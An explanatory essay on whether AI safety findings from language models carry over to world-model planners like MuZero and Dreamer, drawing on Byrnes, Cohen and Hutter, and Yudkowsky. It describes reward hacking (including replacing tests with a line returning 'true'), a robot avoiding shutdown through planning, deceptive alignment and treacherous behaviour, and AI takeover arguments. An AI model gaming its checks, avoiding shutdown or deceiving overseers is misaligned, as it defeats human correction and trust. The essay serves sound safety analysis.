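# Alignment of planning agents that never learned from human text

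## What separates a language model from an agent that plans with a learned model?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent is a program that acts in an environment and learns from a reward, a number it receives after its actions. The two categories overlap, because companies train language models with RL and let them operate computers. But a language model starts by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. MuZero, a program that Google DeepMind built to play board games and video games, learned to predict its games by playing them, without any human writing, and used those predictions to choose its moves.

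AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, and most of the recent evidence about it comes from language models. Steven Byrnes, who has spent years on the alignment of RL agents, estimates in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that more than 90% of safety and alignment researchers now focus on language models. Whether their findings hold for a program like MuZero, which learns without human text, depends on what that text contributes to language models.

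### A robot in a maze

Suppose a small wheeled robot, the agent, is in a maze, its environment, that contains a charging station. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each move. The robot gets 1 for reaching the charger, which ends the run, and 0 for every other move. The robot chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that might, for example, have it turn left at a certain junction with probability 0.7. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that adjusts the policy to make actions more likely when they lead to higher reward.

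A reward that arrives only at the charger gives no guidance at a junction several moves away. Most RL agents therefore also learn a value function, an estimate of the total future reward from a situation. Designers usually count later rewards for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the value of a situation is the expected size of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward for the next move, R₂ for the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9 and sensible driving, a square one move from the charger is worth 1, a square two moves away 0.9, and a square three moves away 0.81.

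The last ingredient, a world model, is optional. It is a learned predictor of what follows from each action. Suppose the robot stands at a junction where the charger is three moves away to the left and seven to the right. The world model predicts which square each turn leads to, and the value function scores those squares at 0.9 and 0.59. One more step of discounting makes the left turn worth 0.81 and the right turn 0.53, so the robot goes left. The robot has compared the two turns before moving. A robot with no world model can also learn to turn left, but only through many real trials. An agent that uses a world model's predictions to choose or learn its actions is a world-model planner, and selecting actions by their predicted outcomes is consequentialist planning.

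The designer gives the robot only a reward of 1 at the charger, so the robot never sees how a person would drive.

### Where human behaviour enters a language model

A different robot could be trained on recordings of ten thousand people steering through mazes. Training adjusts this robot until, at each junction, it outputs the command a person would have given. This method, called imitation learning, needs no reward function, and the resulting robot drives like a person, including taking the detours a person would take.

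Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, does this with text. The network assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and training raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. The result is a base model, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical applications. In *Foom & Doom 2* Byrnes calls pretraining a magical transmutation of observations into behaviour. Once the network predicts that the next letter is "a", the system writes "a". If the planning robot were given the recordings of human drivers, they would improve only its world model. It would learn where the corridors lead but would still steer by reward.

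Human behaviour enters a language model during pretraining, before the model receives any reward. The knowledge and tendencies it has at that point are its language prior, which post-training then shapes. Anthropic describes both steps for Claude Sonnet 5.5, with pretraining for language capabilities followed by substantial post-training to make it an assistant that behaves according to the company's stated values.

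Post-training usually opens with supervised fine-tuning, which is more imitation, this time of well-chosen example answers. RL from human feedback (RLHF) follows. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to a request, people rank them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. RL then trains the language model to maximise the average of

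r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to request x. The second term is the KL penalty, which grows with the statistical distance between the policy in training, π, and a reference policy, π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage. β sets the strength of the penalty. At this stage, people judge answers that the model already produces.

The newest stage, RL on verifiable rewards (RLVR), does not use human judgements. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced this method, which keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks results. A correct answer to a mathematics problem gets a fixed reward, and any other answer gets zero. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), called RLVR the new major training stage of 2025. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip tuning on human preferences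 for reasoning and agent work and go straight from a fine-tuned model to RL.

RLVR still draws on the language prior. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to one problem and, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains, compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two answers in eight are right and a right answer gets a reward of 1, the average is 0.25, so the right answers count +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a larger-scale case from the OctoThinker project, in which one GRPO recipe produced strong gains in reasoning on Alibaba's Qwen models but failed entirely on Meta's Llama. The guide attributes the difference to Qwen's existing habits of self-correction, which RL could reinforce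 and which Llama lacked.

To illustrate how much of a finished model's competence comes from pretraining, Byrnes offers figures for a difficult proof that he admits are made up. The chance of a correct answer might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after RLVR. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for 47 of the total improvement of about 49.5 powers of ten, which fits his view that post-training mostly favours some pretrained patterns of behaviour over others. The calculation is less informative about which patterns post-training favours, which is what matters for safety. He grants that the rule of thumb may fail if RLVR grows enough.

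### The problems researchers posed before ChatGPT

Three worries about RL agents are older than the chatbots, and the maze is enough to illustrate them.

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is scoring high reward in a way the designer did not want. Suppose the designer adds 0.2 for every move, to stop the robot from idling. Driving straight to a charger three moves away is now worth about 1.35, while circling a block forever is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, so the robot circles. Byrnes's standard example is a real one from the game Coast Runners, where an RL agent scored points by spinning its boat in circles, on fire, instead of finishing the race. He also cites a reward for code that passes its tests, which an agent can collect by replacing the tests with a line that always returns "true".

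In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a goal that matches the reward only in training, then competently pursues it in new situations. This can happen even when the reward function is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese always lay in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still ran skilfully to that corner. A similar agent in the platform game CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level and usually skipped the coin, though moving the coin around in 2% of the training levels helped a great deal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A small change to the training levels can therefore fix the problem if the designer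 has guessed what will vary later. The maze needed a larger change, because the mouse kept heading for the corner until the region that could hold the cheese was quite large.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. In the junction example, the left turn was worth 0.81 and the right turn 0.53. If a person in the left corridor switches the robot off half the time, and the world model predicts this, the left turn is worth only 0.405 and the robot takes the longer route to the right. Nobody rewarded the robot for avoiding the switch, and the same thing can happen with any other destination in place of the charger. Byrnes compares such a plan to packing a lunch because the cafeteria may be closed. Langosco and colleagues trace the general argument, that systems with a wrong goal may seek power and deceive their operators,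 to papers from 2008 and 2021. Such behavior goes far beyond a detour in a maze and would require a world model that covers people and their likely actions, whereas MuZero's model covered only its games.

All three were framed around reward-maximising agents, before language models became dominant. Byrnes recalls in *Foom & Doom 2* that specification gaming was a main topic of alignment discussion in the 2010s but became something of a joke after ChatGPT, because people who ask a chatbot to help them make paperclips get ordinary help.

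*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, an essay by a researcher who spent thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking, argues that many of these arguments mistakenly equate RL with reward maximisation. Reward shapes a policy during training, but it does not follow that the finished system aims at reward. The mouse, for example, was rewarded for getting cheese but went to a corner. The objection seems weaker against an agent like the planning robot, which ranks predicted outcomes before it moves. The robot ranks them by a learned value function that may differ from the reward function, so the critic is right that it need not aim at reward, but it does aim at outcomes that the value function ranks highly.

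### Language, human data and world models

Using no language, training on no human data and using a world model are separate properties, and an agent can have any one without the others, though people often treat them as a single alternative to language models.

The robot that copies recorded drivers learns human habits without having language. Two robots that earn reward only when both reach the charger could develop their own signals, a kind of language learned without human data. Either kind of system can have a world model. A planner might even learn its world model from human video and then choose its actions by reward alone. Its predictions would then draw on human data, but its habits would not come from that data.

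| Agent | Language | Human data | Separate world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base language model | yes | yes | no |
| Robot copying recorded drivers | no | yes | no |
| Robots with their own signals | yes | no | no |
| Mouse of Langosco and colleagues | no | no | no |
| Planner with a world model from human video | no | yes | yes |
| MuZero | no | no | yes |

(A language model may well contain a good deal of knowledge about how the world works. The last column asks for a predictor that the system uses to compare actions.)

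The distinction matters because each property brings different dangers. An agent without language produces no written reasoning for an overseer to read. Without human data, training has no human habits to select from, and a KL penalty has no human-like policy to keep the agent's policy close to. A world model makes consequentialist planning possible, but it also makes model exploitation possible, where the agent chooses a plan because the model wrongly predicts that it will do well.

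The mouse and the CoinRun agent were plain networks trained by RL on screen pixels, with no world model. They show that goal misgeneralisation can happen without planning, but not whether planning makes it worse.

### Byrnes's claim

MuZero and Dreamer, an agent that trains inside its own world model, both have all three properties. The question is which safety results from language models depend on training on human text, and whether reward hacking, unreadable representations and unlimited pursuit of a goal return in agents trained without it.

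Byrnes thinks they do return. He expects the most powerful future AI to be what he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), a type of RL agent nobody has invented yet, with a policy that acts, a value function that scores and a world model that predicts. He writes that its safety profile "has more in common with MuZero than with LLMs", though it would not be exactly like either. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), he argues that random actions never build a company or a new science, so a system that does such things must get its competence somewhere. He sees imitation of competent people and consequentialist planning as the only two sources that work in practice. In his argument, a system that imitates people picks up human restraint along with the skill, but a planner uses any means available to maximise its objective unless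 programmers find a way to prevent it, and he says that nobody yet knows how.

There are two claims here. The first is a forecast about which kind of AI will matter. By Byrnes's own estimate in *Foom & Doom 1*, probably more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as being on a continuous path to superintelligence. The second claim is about the safety of RL agents, and it could be true even if the forecast is false. Byrnes argues that the safety claim would still apply in that case, because language models could go far beyond human knowledge only by drawing on consequentialist planning, which would also make them ruthless.

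A reader who replied to the essay disputed that last step, arguing that a system built on human imitation might keep human-like goals while it becomes a better planner. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about millions of language models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. He argued that any process that let them keep making discoveries would have to select ideas by their results, and that the influence of pretraining would disappear over the centuries. He may be right, but the language models that companies train today get far less RL than that, and researchers can measure how much of what the models learned from humans survives it.

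## How do MuZero and Dreamer decide what to do?

The maze robot compared two turns by looking one move ahead. MuZero looks many moves ahead before each action. DreamerV3, a version of Dreamer that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, compares possible futures during training and then acts without looking ahead. Both agents score a possible future using nearly the same sum, which is short enough to work out by hand.

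### A two-step lookahead

Suppose the designer also wants the robot to clean, and adds small rewards for sweeping dusty squares. The robot can turn left or right now, and left or right again at the next junction, so it has four plans. For each plan, the world model predicts a reward r₁ for the first move and r₂ for the second. The value function then supplies v, its estimate for the square where the plan ends. The score of the plan is

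r₁ + γr₂ + γ²v

With γ = 0.9 as before, γ² is 0.81.

| Plan | r₁ | r₂ | v | Score | Score if r₁ on the right is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| Left, right | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Right, left | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.686 | 0.886 |
| Right, right | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.632 | 0.832 |

The best plan is to go left twice, which ends beside the charger, so the robot goes left. It expects no reward on either move, so the plan's whole score comes from the value estimate at the end.

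Now the designer raises the reward for the first dusty square on the right from 0.2 to 0.4. If the value estimates don't change, the best plan is "right, left" and the robot turns right. The choice changes once that reward passes 0.324. The designer may have thought of the dust as a minor extra, but that view is not part of the sum. The robot would also turn right if the reward were still 0.2 and the world model wrongly predicted 0.4, which would be model exploitation.

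With two actions available at each step, there are four possible two-step plans and 1,024 possible ten-step plans. A Go board has 361 points, so a Go program cannot score every plan and has to choose which ones to examine.

### MuZero searches before every move

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which is built from three learned functions. The representation function turns recent observations, such as the last eight positions in Go or the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a policy. To look five moves ahead, MuZero applies the representation function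 once and the dynamics function five times, without ever producing a picture of the future board.

MuZero uses these functions in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the present position and moves down the tree. At each point it takes the action with the highest sum of its average score so far and a bonus. The bonus is large for actions to which the policy gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the search visits them more often. When the simulation reaches an untried action, the dynamics function adds one new hidden state to the tree and the prediction function evaluates it. The program then computes the sum from the maze example, with one reward for each move on the path, and updates the average scores along the path.

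Most simulations therefore go to branches that already look good. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, MuZero chooses among actions based on how often the search visited each one.

All the training data come from the program's own games. For each board game, 1,000 of Google's TPU chips played games while 16 others trained the network on the most recent million. Training takes a position from a stored game, runs the model forward five steps along the moves that MuZero actually played, and corrects three predictions at each step:

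- The predicted reward should match the reward that followed.
- The predicted policy should match the proportions in which the search visited the actions.
- The predicted value should match the final result in a board game (−1, 0 or +1). In Atari it should match the discounted sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's own estimate of what comes after them.

The second target lets MuZero improve without a teacher. The search usually finds better moves than the policy alone would, the policy learns to match the search, and the next search starts from a better policy.

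MuZero learned its games with almost no access to the rules. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, used a simulator of the rules during its search to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero replaces all three with learned predictions. It still receives the list of legal moves for the current position on the board, but not for the positions it considers in the search.

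MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. The best earlier agent, R2D2, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. But in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, MuZero scored zero and the human tester scored 4,753. MuZero had no success to learn from, which also happens to a language model when all its answers are wrong. Unlike a language model, it had no training on human text to make a first success likely.

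Search helped MuZero more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger as the team raised its search time from the 0.1 seconds used in training to 10 seconds. In Atari, the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training.

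### What MuZero's model can leave out

MuZero is trained to predict reward, value and policy, and its hidden state only has to support good predictions of these. Schrittwieser and colleagues do not require the hidden state to hold enough information to reconstruct the screen, or to match the true state of the game.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea an exact form. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each situation. The Bellman update at a situation s is the average of

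r + γv(s′)

where π picks the action, and the model supplies the reward r and the next situation s′. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same updates for every policy and every function in those sets.

A value-equivalent model can be quite wrong about the world. Suppose a right turn really takes the robot to a square by the window with a value of 0.6, but a model predicts that the robot will land on a square by the door, which also has a value of 0.6. If neither move earns a reward, both predictions give an update of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the wrong model is equivalent to the true one for this value function. If we also require the models to agree on a second function, the distance to the nearest person, which differs between the two squares, the wrong model gives a different update and is no longer equivalent. Grimm and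 colleagues prove more generally that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that with all policies and all functions only the true model remains, provided it was among the candidates.

Value-equivalent models are attractive because a small network that has to predict everything may use its capacity on things that don't affect the task. Grimm and colleagues prove that the standard way of fitting a model, which makes the observed transitions as probable as possible, can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one. They count MuZero among the successes that value equivalence explains. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), describes the benefit as being able to ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

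That freedom is a drawback for alignment. If the reward function ignores broken vases, and broken vases do not affect later rewards, a value-equivalent model does not have to predict them. A designer who later wants to penalise breakages may find that the model makes no prediction to which a penalty could apply. But value equivalence only determines what a model may leave out, and finding out what MuZero's hidden states actually contain takes separate experiments.

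### DreamerV3 makes its comparisons in training

DreamerV3's world model does have to account for what the agent sees. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025) describes a model with a running memory. An encoder compresses each image into a short code. A recurrent network, which feeds its output back in at the next step, combines the latest code and action with its memory of everything before. The model predicts the next code from this memory alone, so it can run forward without images. It uses the memory and the code together to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and a decoder reconstructs the image from them.

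Reconstruction has the opposite effect to MuZero's targets because it makes all the information about the observations pass through the hidden state (*MuDreamer*, 2024). On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction error or the reward and value errors from shaping the model's representations, and found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction. DreamerV3 therefore learns about its world mostly from observations, and much less from rewards.

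Two more networks learn inside this model: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is the value function. Training starts from a stored moment of real play. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next code and reward, and the actor picks again, for about 15 steps. The program then works backwards through this imagined sequence and computes a return for each step:

R_t = r_t + γc_t((1 − λ)v_t + λR_{t+1})

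Here c_t is 0 if the episode ends and 1 otherwise, and v_t is the critic's estimate. λ sets how much weight goes to the rest of the imagined sequence and how much to the critic. With λ = 1, the formula becomes the sum from the maze example, extended to 15 steps. DreamerV3 uses λ = 0.95.

Training makes an action more likely if its return exceeds the critic's estimate and less likely if it falls short. Suppose the critic estimates a return of 0.75 from the maze junction. An imagined run of "left, left" returns 0.81, so the actor becomes more likely to turn left there. A run of "right, left" returns 0.686, so turning right becomes less likely. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor trying alternatives.

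MuZero and DreamerV3 both count as world-model planners, but DreamerV3 samples actions from its actor without lookahead when it acts in the actual environment. If the designer raised the dust reward to 0.4, DreamerV3 would keep turning left until more training had changed the actor. MuZero could switch as soon as its reward prediction changed, although its old policy would bias its search toward the left for a while.

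DreamerV3 imagines 15 steps ahead, so anything it has learned about what happens later reaches the actor only through the critic's estimates. In Minecraft, which runs at 20 steps a second, 15 steps last less than a second, while an experienced human player needs about 20 minutes to get a diamond. An error in the critic's estimates could therefore matter as much as an error in the reward function.

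Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with one set of settings on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, from simulated robots to Atari. It matched or beat the best specialised methods in nearly all of them. With 200 million frames of Atari, it outperformed MuZero overall, though not in every game, and used a fraction of the computation. In an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), MuZero scored higher than Dreamer in Ms. Pac-Man (51,310 to 24,079), while Dreamer scored higher in Montezuma's Revenge (1,852 to zero).

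In Minecraft, the player has to gather materials and craft tools in a randomly generated world before reaching a diamond. All ten DreamerV3 training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, each using one graphics processor for nine days. None of the three other RL algorithms the team tested found one. But even by the end of training, DreamerV3 got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, according to the 2023 version of the paper.

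### Planners that learn from recordings of people

Two recent systems closely resemble the planner in Section 1 that learns its world model from human video, and one of them also learned human habits.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play by paid contractors. The recordings include every mouse movement and key press. In the first phase, the world model learns to predict the video from the actions. In the second, the agent learns to imitate the contractors and to predict rewards that the team derived from events logged in the recordings. In the third, RL improves the agent's policy inside the world model. Dreamer 4 does not interact with the game itself until the team tests it.

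As in RLHF, the third phase includes a KL penalty, here with a weight of 0.3. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the policy that imitated the contractors. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls the whole recipe similar in spirit to the one used for language models. So Dreamer 4 has human data and a human-like reference policy, though no language. Section 1's description of Dreamer applies only to DreamerV3.

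Dreamer 4 crafted an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long test episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. Google's Gemma 3, a model trained on images and text, made the pickaxe in 11% after the team trained it to imitate the same contractors. The 0.7% is not directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because DreamerV3 had half-hour episodes and ready-made crafting commands, while Dreamer 4 had to use a mouse and keyboard.

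Dreamer 4's world model needed few recorded actions. When the team supplied actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model achieved 85% of the benefit of having actions for all of them on one measure of image accuracy, and 100% on another. A later version could therefore learn most of its world model from ordinary web video, though the imitation phase would still need recorded actions.

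V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot planner from Meta, uses human data without imitating anyone. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, including YouTube tutorials. They hid parts of each clip and trained the network to predict an encoded version of what was missing. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the aim as learning what is predictable and relevant instead of reconstructing every detail. The team then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The recordings included failures. The team used no labels for task, reward or success, and the predictor learned only how the scene changes when the arm moves.

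V-JEPA 2-AC has no reward function, value function or policy. A person gives it a photograph of the desired result, and it looks for movements that minimise a cost:

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

P is the encoded scene that the model predicts after movements a₁ to a_T, given the arm's position s and the current encoded image z. The encoded goal photograph is z_g, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. The planner samples 800 candidate movements, keeps the best, samples new ones around them and repeats this ten times. It then carries out the first movement, takes a new image and plans again. Each action takes 16 seconds to compute. Yann LeCun, a co-author, also bases his proposal for safe AI on planners that minimise an objective function.

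Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. It picked up a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. When the task was to pick up the object and put it in the right place, it succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box. Octo, a robot model that learned by imitation, succeeded at the same pick-and-place task in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box.

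People did much of the planning in these tests. For each pick-and-place trial, the researchers supplied three photographs showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The system switched from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of steps. In a comparison with another world model, V-JEPA 2-AC looked only one action ahead. The researchers explain that prediction errors build up over longer plans and that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

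| Agent | Human recordings used in training | What scores an outcome | When it compares actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | none | predicted reward and value | before every move |
| DreamerV3 | none | predicted reward and value | during training |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of Minecraft play, for the world model, the reward model and the starting policy | predicted reward and value, with a KL penalty | during training |
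| V-JEPA 2-AC | over 1 million hours of internet video and under 62 hours of a remote-controlled arm, for the world model only | distance from a goal photograph | before every move |

(The MuZero team did use human play in one of its Atari tests, to choose starting positions, but not in training.)

### Where a designer's intention can enter

An agent that has never read human text can still reflect a good deal of human judgement. Designers have five places to put it.

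The first is the reward. In Minecraft, Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 a reward of 1 for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, starting with a log of wood. Each item earned a reward only once per episode, so the agent could not accumulate reward by collecting logs forever, as the maze robot did by circling a block. The researchers also subtracted 0.01 for each heart of health lost and added 0.01 for each heart regained. One new item is therefore worth a hundred hearts, so the agent has little reason to avoid injury except that death ends the episode.

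DreamerV3 used no human data, but people also adapted its Minecraft environment to suit an agent that learns without any. Breaking a block in Minecraft normally means holding down a mouse button for hundreds of steps. An untrained agent choosing at random among 25 actions has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ of doing this for 400 steps. The DreamerV3 paper notes that nobody could discover the behaviour from scratch without prior knowledge of how humans use computers. The researchers therefore followed earlier work and made blocks break faster.

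Designers can also choose the training data. MuZero and DreamerV3 generate their own, so their designers influence it only indirectly. Dreamer 4 learned from footage that its designers could select directly. Half of the footage in each batch showed a contractor completing one of 20 chosen tasks, and the agent imitated only that half. The world model learned from the other half, an unselected sample, because a model trained on successes would have predicted too optimistically.

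Cost terms and limits on actions are the fourth place. Dreamer 4's KL penalty is one example. Assran and colleagues limited each movement of V-JEPA 2-AC's arm to about 13 centimetres to keep the predictions accurate, because the training data contained few larger movements. A designer could use the same method for safety. MuZero's training has no term that keeps its play close to anyone else's.

Finally, the agent's choice depends on its search budget, which is how many plans it examines and how far ahead it looks. With a larger budget, the agent finds plans that score higher according to its model, but whether they are better in reality depends on the model and the reward. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that extra search helped less in Atari than in Go because MuZero's model of Atari was less accurate.

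## What does training on human text contribute to good behaviour?

V-JEPA 2-AC learned from internet video of people, but it was not trained to make its robot arm imitate them. Pretraining teaches a language model to write much as people do. Byrnes believes that this imitation accounts for most of the good behaviour of current chatbots, and that an agent trained without it would have no such behaviour to build on.

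### Byrnes's argument from imitation

Suppose an AI system proves a difficult theorem. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that if the system is a current language model, 99% of the reason it wrote the right symbols is imitation, meaning that a person would have written them in a similar situation. If it is one of the RL agents he expects in future, the reason would be planning, meaning that the symbols belong to a plan the agent favours because of its past and present rewards.

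Watching people would not change this. Byrnes imagines someone with no social instincts who sees a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns that people who queue get ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds, which is useful if the observer already likes ice cream. In Byrnes's terms, the observer has learned a lot of "is" but no "ought", because watching Ahmed creates no new wish to queue and no concern for whether he gets his ice cream. The observer may even work out what Ahmed is thinking without caring about him, as hunters do with animals they are about to kill.

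A world-model planner is in the same position as this observer. Its world model may correctly predict that people get upset when a robot pushes into a queue, but the prediction affects the robot's choice only if the reward or value function takes account of it. People do copy each other, but Byrnes argues that they do so because they want to, and selectively: you are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. Pretraining has no such filter, so the network learns to continue the writing of admirable and despicable people by the same method.

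Using Byrnes's made-up odds for a difficult proof, imitation in pretraining accounts for 95% of a language model's improvement on a logarithmic scale. That figure depends heavily on the choice of scale. On an ordinary scale, RLVR's step from 1% to 30% is nearly all of the improvement. The figure also depends on the starting odds. A longer proof might start at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of 10⁻⁵⁰, which would raise pretraining's share to 97% with no change in the training. The logarithmic scale is suited to asking where the candidate behaviours come from, and the ordinary scale to asking what the finished system usually does. Byrnes also has a reason for crediting pretraining that doesn't rely on invented numbers. He thinks RL changes a model's weights much less than pretraining does, because RLVR spends most of its computation on writing answers and relatively little on updating the network.

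The safety argument needs one more step, which some numbers (also invented) can illustrate. Suppose that out of 100 ways a pretrained model might respond to people, 57 are nice and stay nice when circumstances change, 3 are nice only until betrayal would benefit the model, and 40 are grumpy or incoherent. Human raters mark down the 40, so RLHF mostly removes them. The raters can't tell the 57 from the 3, because both look nice, so the finished model keeps the original 19 to 1 ratio of reliably nice responses to treacherous ones. Byrnes thinks real models got a favourable ratio only from internet text, where nice behaviour rarely turns out to be the first stage of a plot. He expects RLVR to make the ratio worse. An agent that never imitated anyone would not start with the 57 reliably nice ways of responding.

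Byrnes has not measured this ratio, and he lists several reasons why a model might not inherit human behaviour so neatly. Much of the training text is fiction or raw data. A model may also generalise in ways that no person would. For example, users can get round a model's restrictions with odd prompts, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats.

### Would a perfect imitator be safe?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen of Berkeley and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A program that seized control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a human, so better training should make this outcome less likely. With a long-term RL planner, better training may make it more likely, because the planner becomes more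 competent at getting reward, whatever that takes.

Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would be dangerous anyway. In one, David Krueger argues that "achieve X in the best way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so a network might learn the simpler one and start by taking over the world to make sure of X. They reply that even very thorough human work, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world first, and that a system clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to notice the difference.

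Gwern Branwen imagined a language model that concludes it is writing the story of a superintelligence and continues the plot. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human writing such a story doesn't know how to take over the world. A faithful imitation of that writer would describe the takeover as vaguely as novels do, and the plan would not work even if the writer's keyboard were connected to the internet.

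The hardest case is deceptive alignment, an idea from Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A network might contain a planner with its own goal that imitates people during training, so that training does not change it, and then pursues its goal after release. Cohen and Hutter object that during training this planner's only useful job is the trivial one of approving the human-like output. Training keeps adjusting the weights to improve predictions, so it should gradually repurpose the planner's part of the network for something more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the design of the network, and some designs use the same weights for several purposes.

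The argument works better against extinction than against other disasters. No human has gained total control over humanity, but we can't infer from this how an ordinary person would behave with a million tireless copies of himself, because nobody has had that advantage. Many people have also committed fraud or supported dictators, and a good imitator could do the same. A larger limitation is that Cohen and Hutter defend only systems that purely imitate. Every major chatbot has also been trained with RL, sometimes with a KL penalty to keep it near its starting policy, and their argument doesn't determine how much RL a model can undergo before it no longer counts as an imitator.

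### The actress

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejects the word "imitator". In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he points out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A web page might list the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The person who wrote the list only had to multiply the primes. A network that reads from left to right reaches the product first and would have to factor it to predict the primes, and nobody knows how to do that in reasonable time if the primes are large enough.

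To predict which word you will misspell, a network likewise needs to know your weaknesses but doesn't need to share them. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who plays you so well that she makes your errors on cue, though she is not as error-prone as you are. He concludes that because the network's task is different from being a person, and harder, it would be surprising if the network ended up thinking as people do.

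Readers objected to the last step. One noted that Yudkowsky had shown that the training task is prediction, but that this does not establish what kind of thing the trained network is. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) extends the objection to humans, who can also be described, at one level, as predictors of their own sense data.

Byrnes doesn't accept Yudkowsky's argument either, and replies that if a model writes a good proof because people write such proofs, imitation explains its competence, even if its internal computation is nothing like human thought. This seems right for situations that resemble the training text, where the actress and the person do the same things. They could behave differently in a situation the text never covered, or after a lot of further training for something other than prediction. Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to expect them to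 differ, but we can't predict from it how the actress would behave. Cohen and Hutter's point about the rock also counts against an actress with secret plans, since those plans would not improve her performance during pretraining.

### Knowing human values and acting on them

An actress can know what her character values without valuing it herself. Much of a long argument between MIRI and its critics depends on this distinction. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) separated the problem of specifying a function that ranks outcomes roughly as people would from the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what that function ranks highly. He argued that MIRI's researchers had expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4 had come close to solving the first.

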